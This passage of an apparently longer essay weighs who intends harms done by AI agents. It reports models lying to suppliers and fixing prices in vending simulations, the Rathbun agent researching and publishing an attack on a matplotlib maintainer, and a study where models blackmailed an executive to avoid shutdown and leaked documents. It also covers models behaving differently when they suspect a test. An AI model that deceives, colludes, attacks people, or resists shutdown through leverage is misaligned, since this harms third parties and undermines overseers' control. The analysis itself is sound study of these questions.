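| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
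| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it |

Opus 5.5's lies could be methodical. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices.

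GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying. Lying was therefore neither necessary for profit nor a virtually certain result of asking for it, so an operator doesn't intend lies, directly or obliquely, just by writing such a prompt. *Operational Agency* similarly suggests that a goal such as maximising user engagement "at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence rather than specific intent. By contrast, designing an AI's reward function to get around copyright protections would be direct evidence of specific intent to infringe.

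The operator's knowledge of the model can change this. Suppose a firm has read that Opus 5 joined a cartel in six Arena games out of six, and puts it in charge of pricing with the same prompt and a way to email competitors. The firm is at least consciously taking a substantial risk. Six games are too few to show that collusion is virtually certain, since a model that colludes in 60 per cent of games would still collude in all six about one time in twenty. Another hundred games with the same result would bring the firm much closer to oblique intent.

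TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the simulated result doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a live system. The models often recognise the simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. Suspecting a test can also make a model more cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the later Claude Fable 5.2, says that the model suspected a test throughout, took customer complaints for exam questions, traded timidly and finished twelfth.

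Andon Labs now also has agents start real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The businesses on its page have real customers, though each has made at most four sales and all are losing money. Software has also fixed prices outside simulations. Köbis and colleagues point to a rent-setting algorithm that engaged in unlawful price-fixing and whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

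### "I meant by honest means"

The operator's best defence is that a broad goal implicitly excludes illegal means. A director who tells a sales manager to do whatever it takes this quarter has not authorised burglary, and both of them know this without the director listing every crime to avoid. The operator can also argue that she relied on the standards developers publish for their models' honesty.

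This defence fails for the dial. If "maximize profit" implicitly meant "by honest reports only", it would do the same thing as "maximize accuracy", and there would be no reason to choose it. At least on the first day, the defence is much better for the vending machine, where honest profit is possible.

An unspoken condition only protects other people if the agent follows it. Scruples and fear of prison can restrain a human manager. To see what would restrain a model, Köbis and colleagues added reminders to the requests for full cheating. One said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, another said that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest, and the bluntest forbade misreporting. They put each reminder either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 responded well to all of them, but the other three models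 still cheated most of the time unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. Milder reminders worked better in the tax task. Because models often cheated even when reminded to be honest, an operator had little reason to count on their honesty without a reminder.

Those tests were harsher than a case in which the operator merely asks for profit, because the reminder had to counteract an explicit request to cheat. Current models also follow some unspoken limits and ignore others. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, yet it lied to suppliers and fixed prices. An operator who saw only the refusal could reasonably think too highly of the model.

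So the defence can fully answer a charge of intending the lies but does much less against a charge of recklessness. It gets weaker as the operator learns more. Once she has read an email with invented prices, she knows the agent isn't following the condition she had in mind, and if she changes nothing, she can no longer rely on that condition. Adding "obey the law" to the prompt isn't enough to establish the defence either, because an operator may write it as cover while setting a target that no honest agent could reach.

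### Evidence of the operator's mind

It's easy to read too much into a prompt, even though it's the obvious place to start looking for intent. When Köbis and colleagues asked outside raters to classify the instructions, the raters saw a request for cheating in 40 per cent of them, while the writers reported asking for it in 25 per cent. The writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted, or the raters may have been too suspicious. Earlier drafts are more informative than the final wording. If an operator deleted a line forbidding false statements after profits fell, she plainly knew what effect it had.

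An investigator should also look for what the operator expected to happen. Participants in study 3 had to state what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. Businesses rarely leave such an explicit record, but they do make forecasts. A vending company that expects complaints but budgets nothing for refunds has presumably planned not to pay them.

The choice of model can also be evidence. In a supplementary experiment, participants could choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were also more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm that tried three models and kept the one that invented quotes has done something similar, if whoever made the choice had seen the quotes. Test results and the messages about them should show whether they had.

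Investigators also need to know what reached the operator while the agent was running. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers into its notes. Such a note doesn't show what the operator knew if the operator never opened it, so investigators need access logs as well as the notes. They should also check whether and when anyone switched off alerts or stopped forwarding complaints, because a change made just after the first complaint suggests wilful blindness. In a company, the employee who read the complaint may not be the one who wrote the prompt, and the same difficulty arises with Grok's changed instructions.

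Engineers can rerun the agent with and without a line forbidding false statements, and with other models. This would show how likely the lies were and how easily the operator could have prevented them, but not whether she knew either at the time. Her reaction to the first lie she discovered is better evidence of that. If she added the prohibition and accepted a lower profit, it is hard to argue that she had wanted the lies all along. But if she read the invented quotes and raised the profit target, her instructions probably never carried an unspoken condition of honesty.

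## An agent's attack on a software maintainer, and the file that set its character

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Its operator denied asking for the attack. When people complained, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for days.

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent with its own blog and its own account on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. It set out to replace one array function with a faster one, a small task from matplotlib's list. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for beginners' work. The agent found three places where the change was safe, measured a 36 per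 cent speed-up and submitted the new code. Shambaugh turned it down because the task was for human contributors.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that he had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The project also requires a human in the loop for new code. (The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it anyway.)

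The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's own work. It found he had made similar improvements, including one of only 25 per cent, and wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. It published the post on its blog and linked to it under the rejected code. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log dated 11 February, puts the search commands under the comment "Research the target" and the post under the heading "Counterattack", and lists "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson. The agent also planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and to document future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

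That campaign seems to have gone no further. The agent posted an apology and attacked nobody else. Everything from the code to the apology happened within 59 hours of continuous activity. But the attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

### What the operator admitted

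The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, as The Decoder reports in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes having Rathbun set its own timers for finding projects, writing fixes and answering comments. Rathbun also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. The operator supervised it with "five to ten word replies", and usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment on its code.

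The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. One company might have processed a harmless code fix and another a search for a GitHub user's past work. This looks like concealment if the operator intended it, but many people switch models to save money. Either way, outsiders can't easily tell whose model wrote the attack.

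The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and gave no reason. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to stop it. The operator knew about the post soon after the attack, so their state of mind from then on is a separate question from what they intended on the day.

### The personality file

The operator also released Rathbun's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's persona. It opens with the statement that the agent is important and not a chatbot, and adds "Your a scientific programming God!" Later lines include "Have strong opinions", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech". The most suggestive line begins "Don't stand down" and continues with advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". An agent with that persona could easily take rejection for not being human as bullying.

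Other lines in the file point the opposite way. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it has "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." It also recommends "charm over cruelty". The agent probably followed the rule about private information, since it drew on Shambaugh's public record. Most people would say it broke the rule against being an asshole, although someone who thinks he is standing up to a bully rarely sees his own behavior that way.

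Under SOUL.md, brevity is also "mandatory" and the agent should use one sentence wherever one will do, yet it wrote 1,100 words. It didn't follow one of the plainest instructions in the file, while apparently acting on some of the vaguest. A line in SOUL.md therefore doesn't have a definite effect, as a line of program code does.

Shambaugh finds the file remarkable for how ordinary it is. It contains no *jailbreak*, a contrived prompt for getting around a model's training, and a blogger he quotes calls it "a very tame configuration". Yet one of his explanations for the attack is that it was a predictable consequence of the file. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because the tamer the file is, the harder it was for the operator to foresee the attack. The case against the operator is stronger if it also rests on the agent's public blog and its standing orders not to ask before replying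 to critics, since a combative persona is fairly harmless in a private chat.

It isn't clear who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, and Rathbun's copy kept it. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file. The operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for agents, and might have picked things up there.

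Small clues suggest that a human wrote both lines. The one about free speech misspells "amendment", which people do far more often than models. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. In the file as he printed it, "Don't stand down" is the only line with curly apostrophes. These clues aren't proof, since an agent can copy a line from elsewhere, including its mistakes. But the operator had a motive to blame the agent for the two lines that look worst. The file also included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, so if the agent wrote the lines, either it disobeyed or the operator ignored what it said.

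An operator can easily prevent this uncertainty by denying the agent permission to edit its SOUL.md. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for every OpenClaw agent they set up in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, and cited Rathbun as the reason. An operator who leaves the permission on accepts instructions that nobody has approved. That makes "the agent wrote that line" a poor excuse, though it is hardly the same as intending whatever the agent writes there.

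### Shambaugh's odds, and what they leave open

Shambaugh put odds on the possible explanations. He thinks the operator probably seeded the file and the agent then altered it, which falls between the first two rows of the table.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | Where intent would lie |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a combative file that the operator wrote | 75%, together with the next row | Perhaps with no human; the operator may be reckless or negligent about the file and the lack of supervision |
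| The agent acted alone, following a file that it had rewritten itself | (included above) | Perhaps with no human; the operator's fault would be letting the agent edit the file and not checking it |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | With the operator, who used the agent much as the espionage group used Claude |
| A human posed as an agent, perhaps with a chatbot's help | 5% | With that human |

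Much of his evidence for the 75 per cent only shows that a model wrote the text. The posts were long, came too quickly for a person to have written them, and were full of phrasing typical of language models. This is evidence against a human impostor, but not against an operator who typed one line of instruction and left the rest to the model.

Shambaugh's evidence for telling those two possibilities apart includes the operator's denial, the agent's comments on GitHub that guidance came only afterwards, and the apology, which a troll would have had little reason to want. Outsiders have logs only of the agent's GitHub activity. He also takes the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was around, but this is weak evidence because the operator, by their own account, was around enough to tell the agent to be more professional. His estimate of 75 per cent may still be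 about right, but it is one careful person's judgement and he didn't calculate it.

The odds are also about who wrote the attack, which doesn't settle who intended it. Suppose the operator wrote "Don't stand down" in the hope that the agent would pick a fight with the first maintainer who rejected it. The agent would then have written the attack alone, which puts the case in the 75 per cent, but the operator would still have intended an attack on somebody, just as a man who rigs a shotgun to a door intends to shoot whoever opens it. One commenter on Shambaugh's blog suspected instead that the operator had asked for an emotional argument against discrimination. That would put the case in the 20 per cent, but the operator might not have wanted a personal attack.

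### How much a personality file can do

Wilson and colleagues, at Columbia University, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept OpenClaw's default files, four had different SOUL.md files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules. The researchers counted the words in each post or comment, and the phrases that signal disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but".

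| Agent | Model | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default file | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 11 |
| "Oracle" file | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 3 |
| "Mirror" file | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 8 |
| "Explainer" file | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 11 |
| "Contrarian" file | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 33 |
| Default file | GPT 5.4 | 96 | 15 |
| Default file | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 14 |
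| Default file | Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 16 |
| Default file | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 20 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file matters most and the model somewhat less, but their design favours that conclusion. They picked personalities to be as different as possible, and the prompt that woke the agents given these personalities told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents with different models got no such reminder. Each condition also had only one agent, so chance could explain some of the differences.

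The study shows that one file can triple how often the same model disagrees with people, and that changing the model while keeping the file the same can nearly double it. We can't tell from either finding how often a quarrelsome agent goes on to research a person's history and publish an attack, which is a much bigger step than disagreeing often.

A more direct test would replay the rejection a hundred times with each of the operator's models, with and without the line "Don't stand down". If every model attacked Shambaugh only when the line was present, the file would be the main cause. If only one model attacked him, its developer would need to explain why. If the attack occurred in three runs out of a hundred, bad luck would have contributed along with the operator's carelessness.

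### A text wants nothing

Even if the replay showed that SOUL.md was the cause, the intent could not literally be in the system prompt. The file has no beliefs, pursues nothing, and is harmless on a computer with no model. If intent belongs to anything on the machine's side, it must be something that the file helps to produce.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe what that might be. A language model's basic job is to continue a text plausibly. If the text begins with a description of a character, the plausible continuation is whatever that character would say next, so the model plays the part. Its training data contains a huge number of characters to draw on, from novels, screenplays, news reports and other sources. On this account, SOUL.md is the description of the character and Shambaugh's rejection is the next event in the story.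 The internet has many examples of programmers reacting badly to a rejected contribution.

Shanahan and colleagues call the underlying system a *simulator* and the characters it plays *simulacra*. In their account, the simulator has no agenda, and they warn against imagining that it secretly uses its characters for its own ends. A character can appear to have goals to the extent that the model plays it convincingly. On this view, "Rathbun wanted revenge" would be true in roughly the way that "Iago wants revenge" is true.

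They also think that the model is more like an improviser than an actor with a script. When asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it can keep its answers consistent without settling on an object. If the player has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different object. Likewise, Rathbun may not have decided to attack before it began writing, and the same file and rejection might have led to a polite appeal instead.

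When an agent writes "Monitor if Scott responds" in a file that the model reads later, that line can steer later choices, as Michael Bratman expects an intention to do. Rathbun's list of next steps has the right form for this, but an apology followed, so the list is poor evidence of a lasting commitment.

The role-play account is limited here because Shanahan and colleagues wrote about *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. They say that further training may blur the line between simulator and character. The models that run agents in 2026 have had a great deal of further training, most of it meant to give them one steady, helpful character. If such a model attacks someone, either the file overrode that character or the training left room for the attack. In the second case, the developer is part of the explanation.

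Calling an agent's behavior role play doesn't make it harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that once an agent can send email or post online, what it does in character has real consequences. Shambaugh's reputation was at stake whether or not anything in the machine was angry with him.

### The network, the running instance or the character

If any part of the AI system intended the attack, it might be the trained network, the particular running copy of that network, or the character. Rathbun is a good test case because its operator kept changing the network.

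The network is the least convincing of these, because Rathbun had used several different ones. The running copy is too short-lived, since an AI company may process one step of a conversation on one machine and the next on another, and neither machine carries a plan between steps.

David Chalmers prefers to identify the interlocutor with a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and memory. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* explains this with Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but is still regarded as one real cart. Rathbun's memory was in its files. Its SOUL.md includes the words "Each session, you wake up fresh" and describes the files as how the agent persists. If a thread can run through files, then a single Rathbun submitted the code, wrote the attack and apologised for it, whichever company's model was running at the time.

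To decide who did something, an investigator mainly has to know which acts belong together, so the useful thing to study is the mechanics of the language model system. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on these mechanics and leaves out phenomenology. That complaint may be fair when the subject is what it is like to talk to a chatbot.

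The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) set out his argument and then attack it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Ten steps of a conversation might run in ten data centres, with only a written record connecting them. Birch compares this to a patient whose second doctor has only the first doctor's notes, which don't make the two doctors one person.

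Keeling and Street answer that two copies of the same model are far more alike than two doctors. This doesn't help with Rathbun, whose models came from different companies. Their main reply, which does help, is that a character exists in the exchange between the user and whatever is answering, rather than inside any one model. By the test of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the character is real if ascribing beliefs and desires to it gives the best predictions. Different models can then keep up one character, as different men take on the name of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

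They don't attribute a mind to every character. When a player named Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the other player can predict the queen's moves at least as well from Roberta's wishes, including her wish to keep the game going, as from the queen's, so there is no need to attribute a second mind to the queen. They argue that a chatbot's character is different because the network behind it has no unified psychology of its own that could explain what the character does.

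On this account, whether the intent can belong to the character Rathbun depends partly on which of Shambaugh's explanations is true. If the operator was directing the agent, then the operator is Roberta, Rathbun is the queen, and we need only the human's mind to explain what the agent did. If the operator really did send only short replies and left the rest to the agent, the operator's wishes explain very little of what it did, and there is a better case that Rathbun had intentions of its own.

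The claim also depends on how well Rathbun's supposed character predicts its behaviour. "It doesn't back down and it calls people out" fits the attack, though that is easy to say in hindsight, and it fits the quick apology badly. Keeling and Street are also writing about conversations, where a user keeps testing and correcting their picture of the character, but Rathbun spent most of its time with timers, files and code. Their conclusion that minded characters are plausible is conditional on Dennett's approach being right.

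The three candidates imply different ways to stop the next attack. Retraining a network won't stop an operator who can switch to another company's network. Shutting down a running copy does little while the files survive, because a timer can start the character again. Rewriting SOUL.md might work, but anyone with an old copy of the file can bring Rathbun back, or run two Rathbuns at once. The discussion of Moltbook covers what GitHub and similar sites can do about such accounts. None of the three candidates can compensate Shambaugh, so even if the character is the best philosophical answer, a court needs the person who kept it running.

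### Defamation without intent to defame

Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory, and under defamation law a publisher can be liable without meaning any harm. In the United States, a private person who sues over a false and damaging statement generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, the publisher need not have acted out of spite.

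A Georgia court applied these rules to a language model in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the journalist Fred Riehl was using ChatGPT when it produced a false claim that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on three independent grounds.

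One was that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the answer came with clear warnings and contradictions. Another was the lack of damages. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Walters admitted he had suffered none, and that he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

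The remaining ground was fault. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason held that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) adds that OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing such errors, while Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. On actual malice, the judge considered what OpenAI's people knew rather than what ChatGPT knew. Walters needed evidence that "anyone at OpenAI", as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes the ruling, could have known that this particular answer was probably false.

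Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that a developer who takes any steps against false output can't have acted with actual malice. That seems too generous to developers, since a company could take such steps and still know that a particular claim was false. Goldman also warns that appeals to industry standards lead to expensive arguments over what the standards are. The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts needn't follow it.

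*Walters* would help the companies whose models Rathbun used. They knew in general that models make things up, but probably nobody at any of them knew about this post before it appeared, and the switching between models made it even less likely that anyone did.

The operator is in a worse position. A blog post that argues a case against a named person doesn't look like a chatbot's answer with warnings attached, and some readers believed it. A reasonable publisher would have read the post before it went up, but the operator had arranged not to. That is a respectable case for negligence if Shambaugh counts as a private person, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking them.

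Actual malice would be harder to prove, because an operator who hasn't read a post doesn't know that it contains anything false. American courts do treat purposeful avoidance of the truth, a concept similar to wilful blindness, as actual malice. But "dont ask me" sounds more like laziness than a deliberate effort to avoid confirming a suspected lie.

Shambaugh would also have to rely on the factual errors that he says the post contained, because calling a man insecure or a hypocrite is mostly opinion, which American law protects. The role-play account suggests a way to investigate those errors. Shanahan and colleagues expect a model that is making something up to give very different answers when it is run again from the same point, and a model with a false "belief" to repeat the same answer. That test could show how an error arose, but not what the operator knew or should have known, which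 decides fault.

The case produced another set of false statements when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated them. AEI's analysis of *Walters* argues that journalists who rely on such output are negligent and reckless, because the ruling treats it as output nobody should take for fact. "Reckless" may be too strong for a reporter in a hurry, but a reporter can check a quotation against a public blog post in about a minute.

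The operator's position also got worse with time. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court considered a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of a bar's men's room. Her husband telephoned and asked the bartender to remove it, and the bartender said he would when he had time. The court held that a jury could find the bar's owners responsible for publishing the message, although they hadn't written it, because they knew about it and left it there. Not every court has followed that reasoning, and a blog differs from a bar's wall. But Rathbun's operator controlled the blog, knew within days what the agent had posted there, and could have removed it quickly.

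## Blackmail in a simulated company: can the model itself intend harm?

Rathbun's operator may have had a larger part in the attack than they admit, and outsiders can't check. That doubt doesn't arise in an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, because the researchers wrote every instruction themselves. They never asked for blackmail, but several leading models blackmailed someone in most of their runs.

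The experiment put sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers in invented companies, where they could read and send email. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes the best-known scene. Claude learns from the company's messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair, and that Claude itself will be shut down at 5 p.m. It writes to Johnson that his wife and the board will receive details of the affair if he goes ahead with the shutdown, and adds, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

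Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In these runs, the company was about to replace the agent, and the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the agent's instructions.

The researchers then tested each pressure separately. To remove the conflict, they told some models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, but the models still resorted to blackmail. In another scene, set at a military contractor, they kept the conflict and removed the threat of replacement, and all sixteen models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a later set of 35 similar scenarios, misbehaviour nearly disappeared when there was neither threat nor opportunity.

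The researchers instructed the models not to endanger people or use anyone's private affairs as leverage, which reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent but did not eliminate it. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training. He also pointed out that the experiment had no monitoring and no human approving the agent's messages, either of which might have stopped the threat. The researchers had not seen such behaviour in real deployments.

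### Was the scene rigged?

Anthropic said at the time that it had limited the models' options to force a decision (Fortune, 2025). Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this makes the results hard to interpret. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. Those attempts lost their funding after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

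Summerfield and colleagues note that the prompts in the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting. They also suspect that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between the two. They consider this formally equivalent to many findings about models that waver between finishing a task and shutting down.

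This is a good reason not to treat 96 per cent as a forecast, but a weaker reason to deny that the model chose the threat, because its few options always included a harmless one, letting the shutdown go ahead. The dessert comparison also fits the blackmail scene less well than the shutdown tests, because no instruction in the scene recommended blackmail. Still, an affair revealed in a short pile of emails strongly hints at blackmail, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers has seen many examples of people acting on such hints.

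One result counts against the idea that the models were only giving the researchers the ending they seemed to want. Claude blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If Claude were only supplying the ending the researchers seemed to want, it should have blackmailed him more often when it concluded that it was being tested. But the researchers didn't assign these conclusions at random, so whatever led Claude to write that it was in a test may also have made it more careful. Claude may also have written that the situation was real as part of playing a role.

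### How newer models score

Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has a perfect score on this evaluation. That is less reassuring if the models can tell they are being tested. In the system card for Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for the blackmail scene and two similar ones. The model had said so often that it was being tested that Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative.

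Other developers' models have improved too. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, reran the blackmail and espionage scenes on four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and saw no harmful action in 48 runs. However, each model ran the blackmail scene only six times, and a model that blackmails in one run out of ten has about a 50% chance of not doing so in six runs.

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, is less encouraging. It found misbehaviour in ten frontier models across model families, at very different rates, and no two models had the same vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate stayed near zero throughout. So the original scenario now rarely produces misbehaviour in Claude, though other scenarios still do in other models.

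### What swapping parts can show

Researchers have run much the same scene with many models and several sets of instructions. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports results for seven smaller models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

| What the researchers changed | What they kept | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The model, among large ones | The scene | 96% for Claude Opus 4, 79% for DeepSeek-R1 |
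| The model, among smaller ones | The scene | 28% for Gemma 3 12B, 18% for Ministral 8B, 3% for Llama 3.1 70B, none for three others |
| Added instructions forbidding it | The model | Down from 96% to 37% |
| Added three permissive lines, including "use all available information" | Ministral 8B | Up from 18% |

Gemma blackmailed about nine times as often as a Llama model almost six times as large, which shows that training matters and that size doesn't explain everything. The comparison between instructions shows that operators can make blackmail more or less likely with a few sentences. But these comparisons don't let us assign a percentage of the responsibility to the model and the rest to the prompt, because the same three lines might have no effect on a model that never blackmails and a large effect on one that is close to doing so.

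The same model given the same prompt can also, by chance, do opposite things in different runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company founder who has quietly paid himself $35,000 before distributing the rest to investors. GPT-5.5 helped him hide the payment in one run and secretly warned the investors in another.

These comparisons can't establish whose intent it is, because the same numbers can arise with or without intent. Suppose a company sends a hundred employees a harsh memo about debts and 28 of them threaten a customer, while at another company the same memo leads to three threats. The memo and the staff both contributed, and each of the 31 people intended a threat. Now suppose 28 out of a hundred boilers of one make crack under high pressure, against three of another make. The pressure and the make both contributed,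 but nobody intended anything. An engineer can use such numbers to decide what to change, but judging whether the model is more like the employee or the boiler requires an account of what it takes to have an intention.

### The case for treating the model as an agent

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physics, from what it is designed to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it is rational, which is called the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives his example of a chess program. An opponent does better by assuming that the program wants to protect its queen than by trying to trace its circuits.

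The review treats the stance as a practical tool that implies nothing about what the program is really like. Dennett went further in his essay "True Believers", where he held that all there is to really having beliefs is being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking this stance. If he was right, showing that the stance works on Claude, and that nothing simpler works as well, would settle whether Claude *really* wanted anything.

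To apply the strategy to the blackmail scene, we assume that the agent wants to stay in service, believes that Johnson can stop the wipe, and believes that Johnson would hate his affair to come out. We would then expect it to pressure Johnson before five o'clock, without needing to know anything about the network's billions of parameters. This expectation also covers methods nobody had listed. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat, but posed as an automated security system and told Johnson's wife about the affair, citing a company policy that didn't exist.

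However, a reflex could produce some of this behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. Researchers could run a similar test in the blackmail scene by adding an email showing that Johnson's wife and the board already know about the affair. A model that acts on beliefs about Johnson would then have no reason to threaten him, while a model that merely associates affairs and shutdowns with threats would continue to do so.

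The intentional stance also doesn't require consciousness, which helps because there is no agreed test for it. The objection that the stance makes thermostats into agents has a sensible answer. We can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but we can predict its behavior just as well from its design, so talk of wanting adds nothing.

### Objections, and how good the replies are

The American philosopher John Searle thought that this approach confuses real minds with things we merely describe as if they had minds. He distinguished three cases. "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, while "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The French sentence "J'ai soif" really does mean "I am thirsty", but it gets that meaning from the people who use it. On this view, the words of a blackmail email have meaning only because people already used English, and the model that produced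 them means nothing by them.

Dennett replied that human purposes are derived as well. He imagined someone who wants to survive into a distant century in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The builder can't foresee every danger, so the robot must find energy, judge risks and make plans for itself. Searle would say that all the robot's purposes are derived from the builder's. Dennett argued that natural selection built us in roughly the way the builder made the robot, and we don't conclude that our purposes are unreal.

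No human in the blackmail scene supplies a purpose for the model to borrow.

The invented company wanted its email handled, and Anthropic had trained Claude not to harm people, so the purpose behind the threat is hard to trace to either. Searle can explain where the email's words got their meaning, but he would have to say that Claude had a purpose only figuratively, as when we say a lawn is thirsty. That position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why attributing the purpose to Claude predicts its behavior so well.

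Another objection is that too many sets of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. The agent may have wanted to survive, it may have cared only about the goal in its instructions and needed to survive to pursue it, or it may have been continuing the story in the way such stories usually go. Each explanation predicts a threat to Johnson. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which attribution is correct, and points out that the same can be true of people. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

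The comparison is fair for small differences, but the difference between wanting to survive and finishing a story isn't small, because it affects what the agent would do in a duller situation with no hint of a plot. That makes it testable. Rival attributions usually predict different behavior in some situation, and researchers can change the scene until they find one. If no possible change would separate two attributions, an investigator doesn't need to decide which is right.

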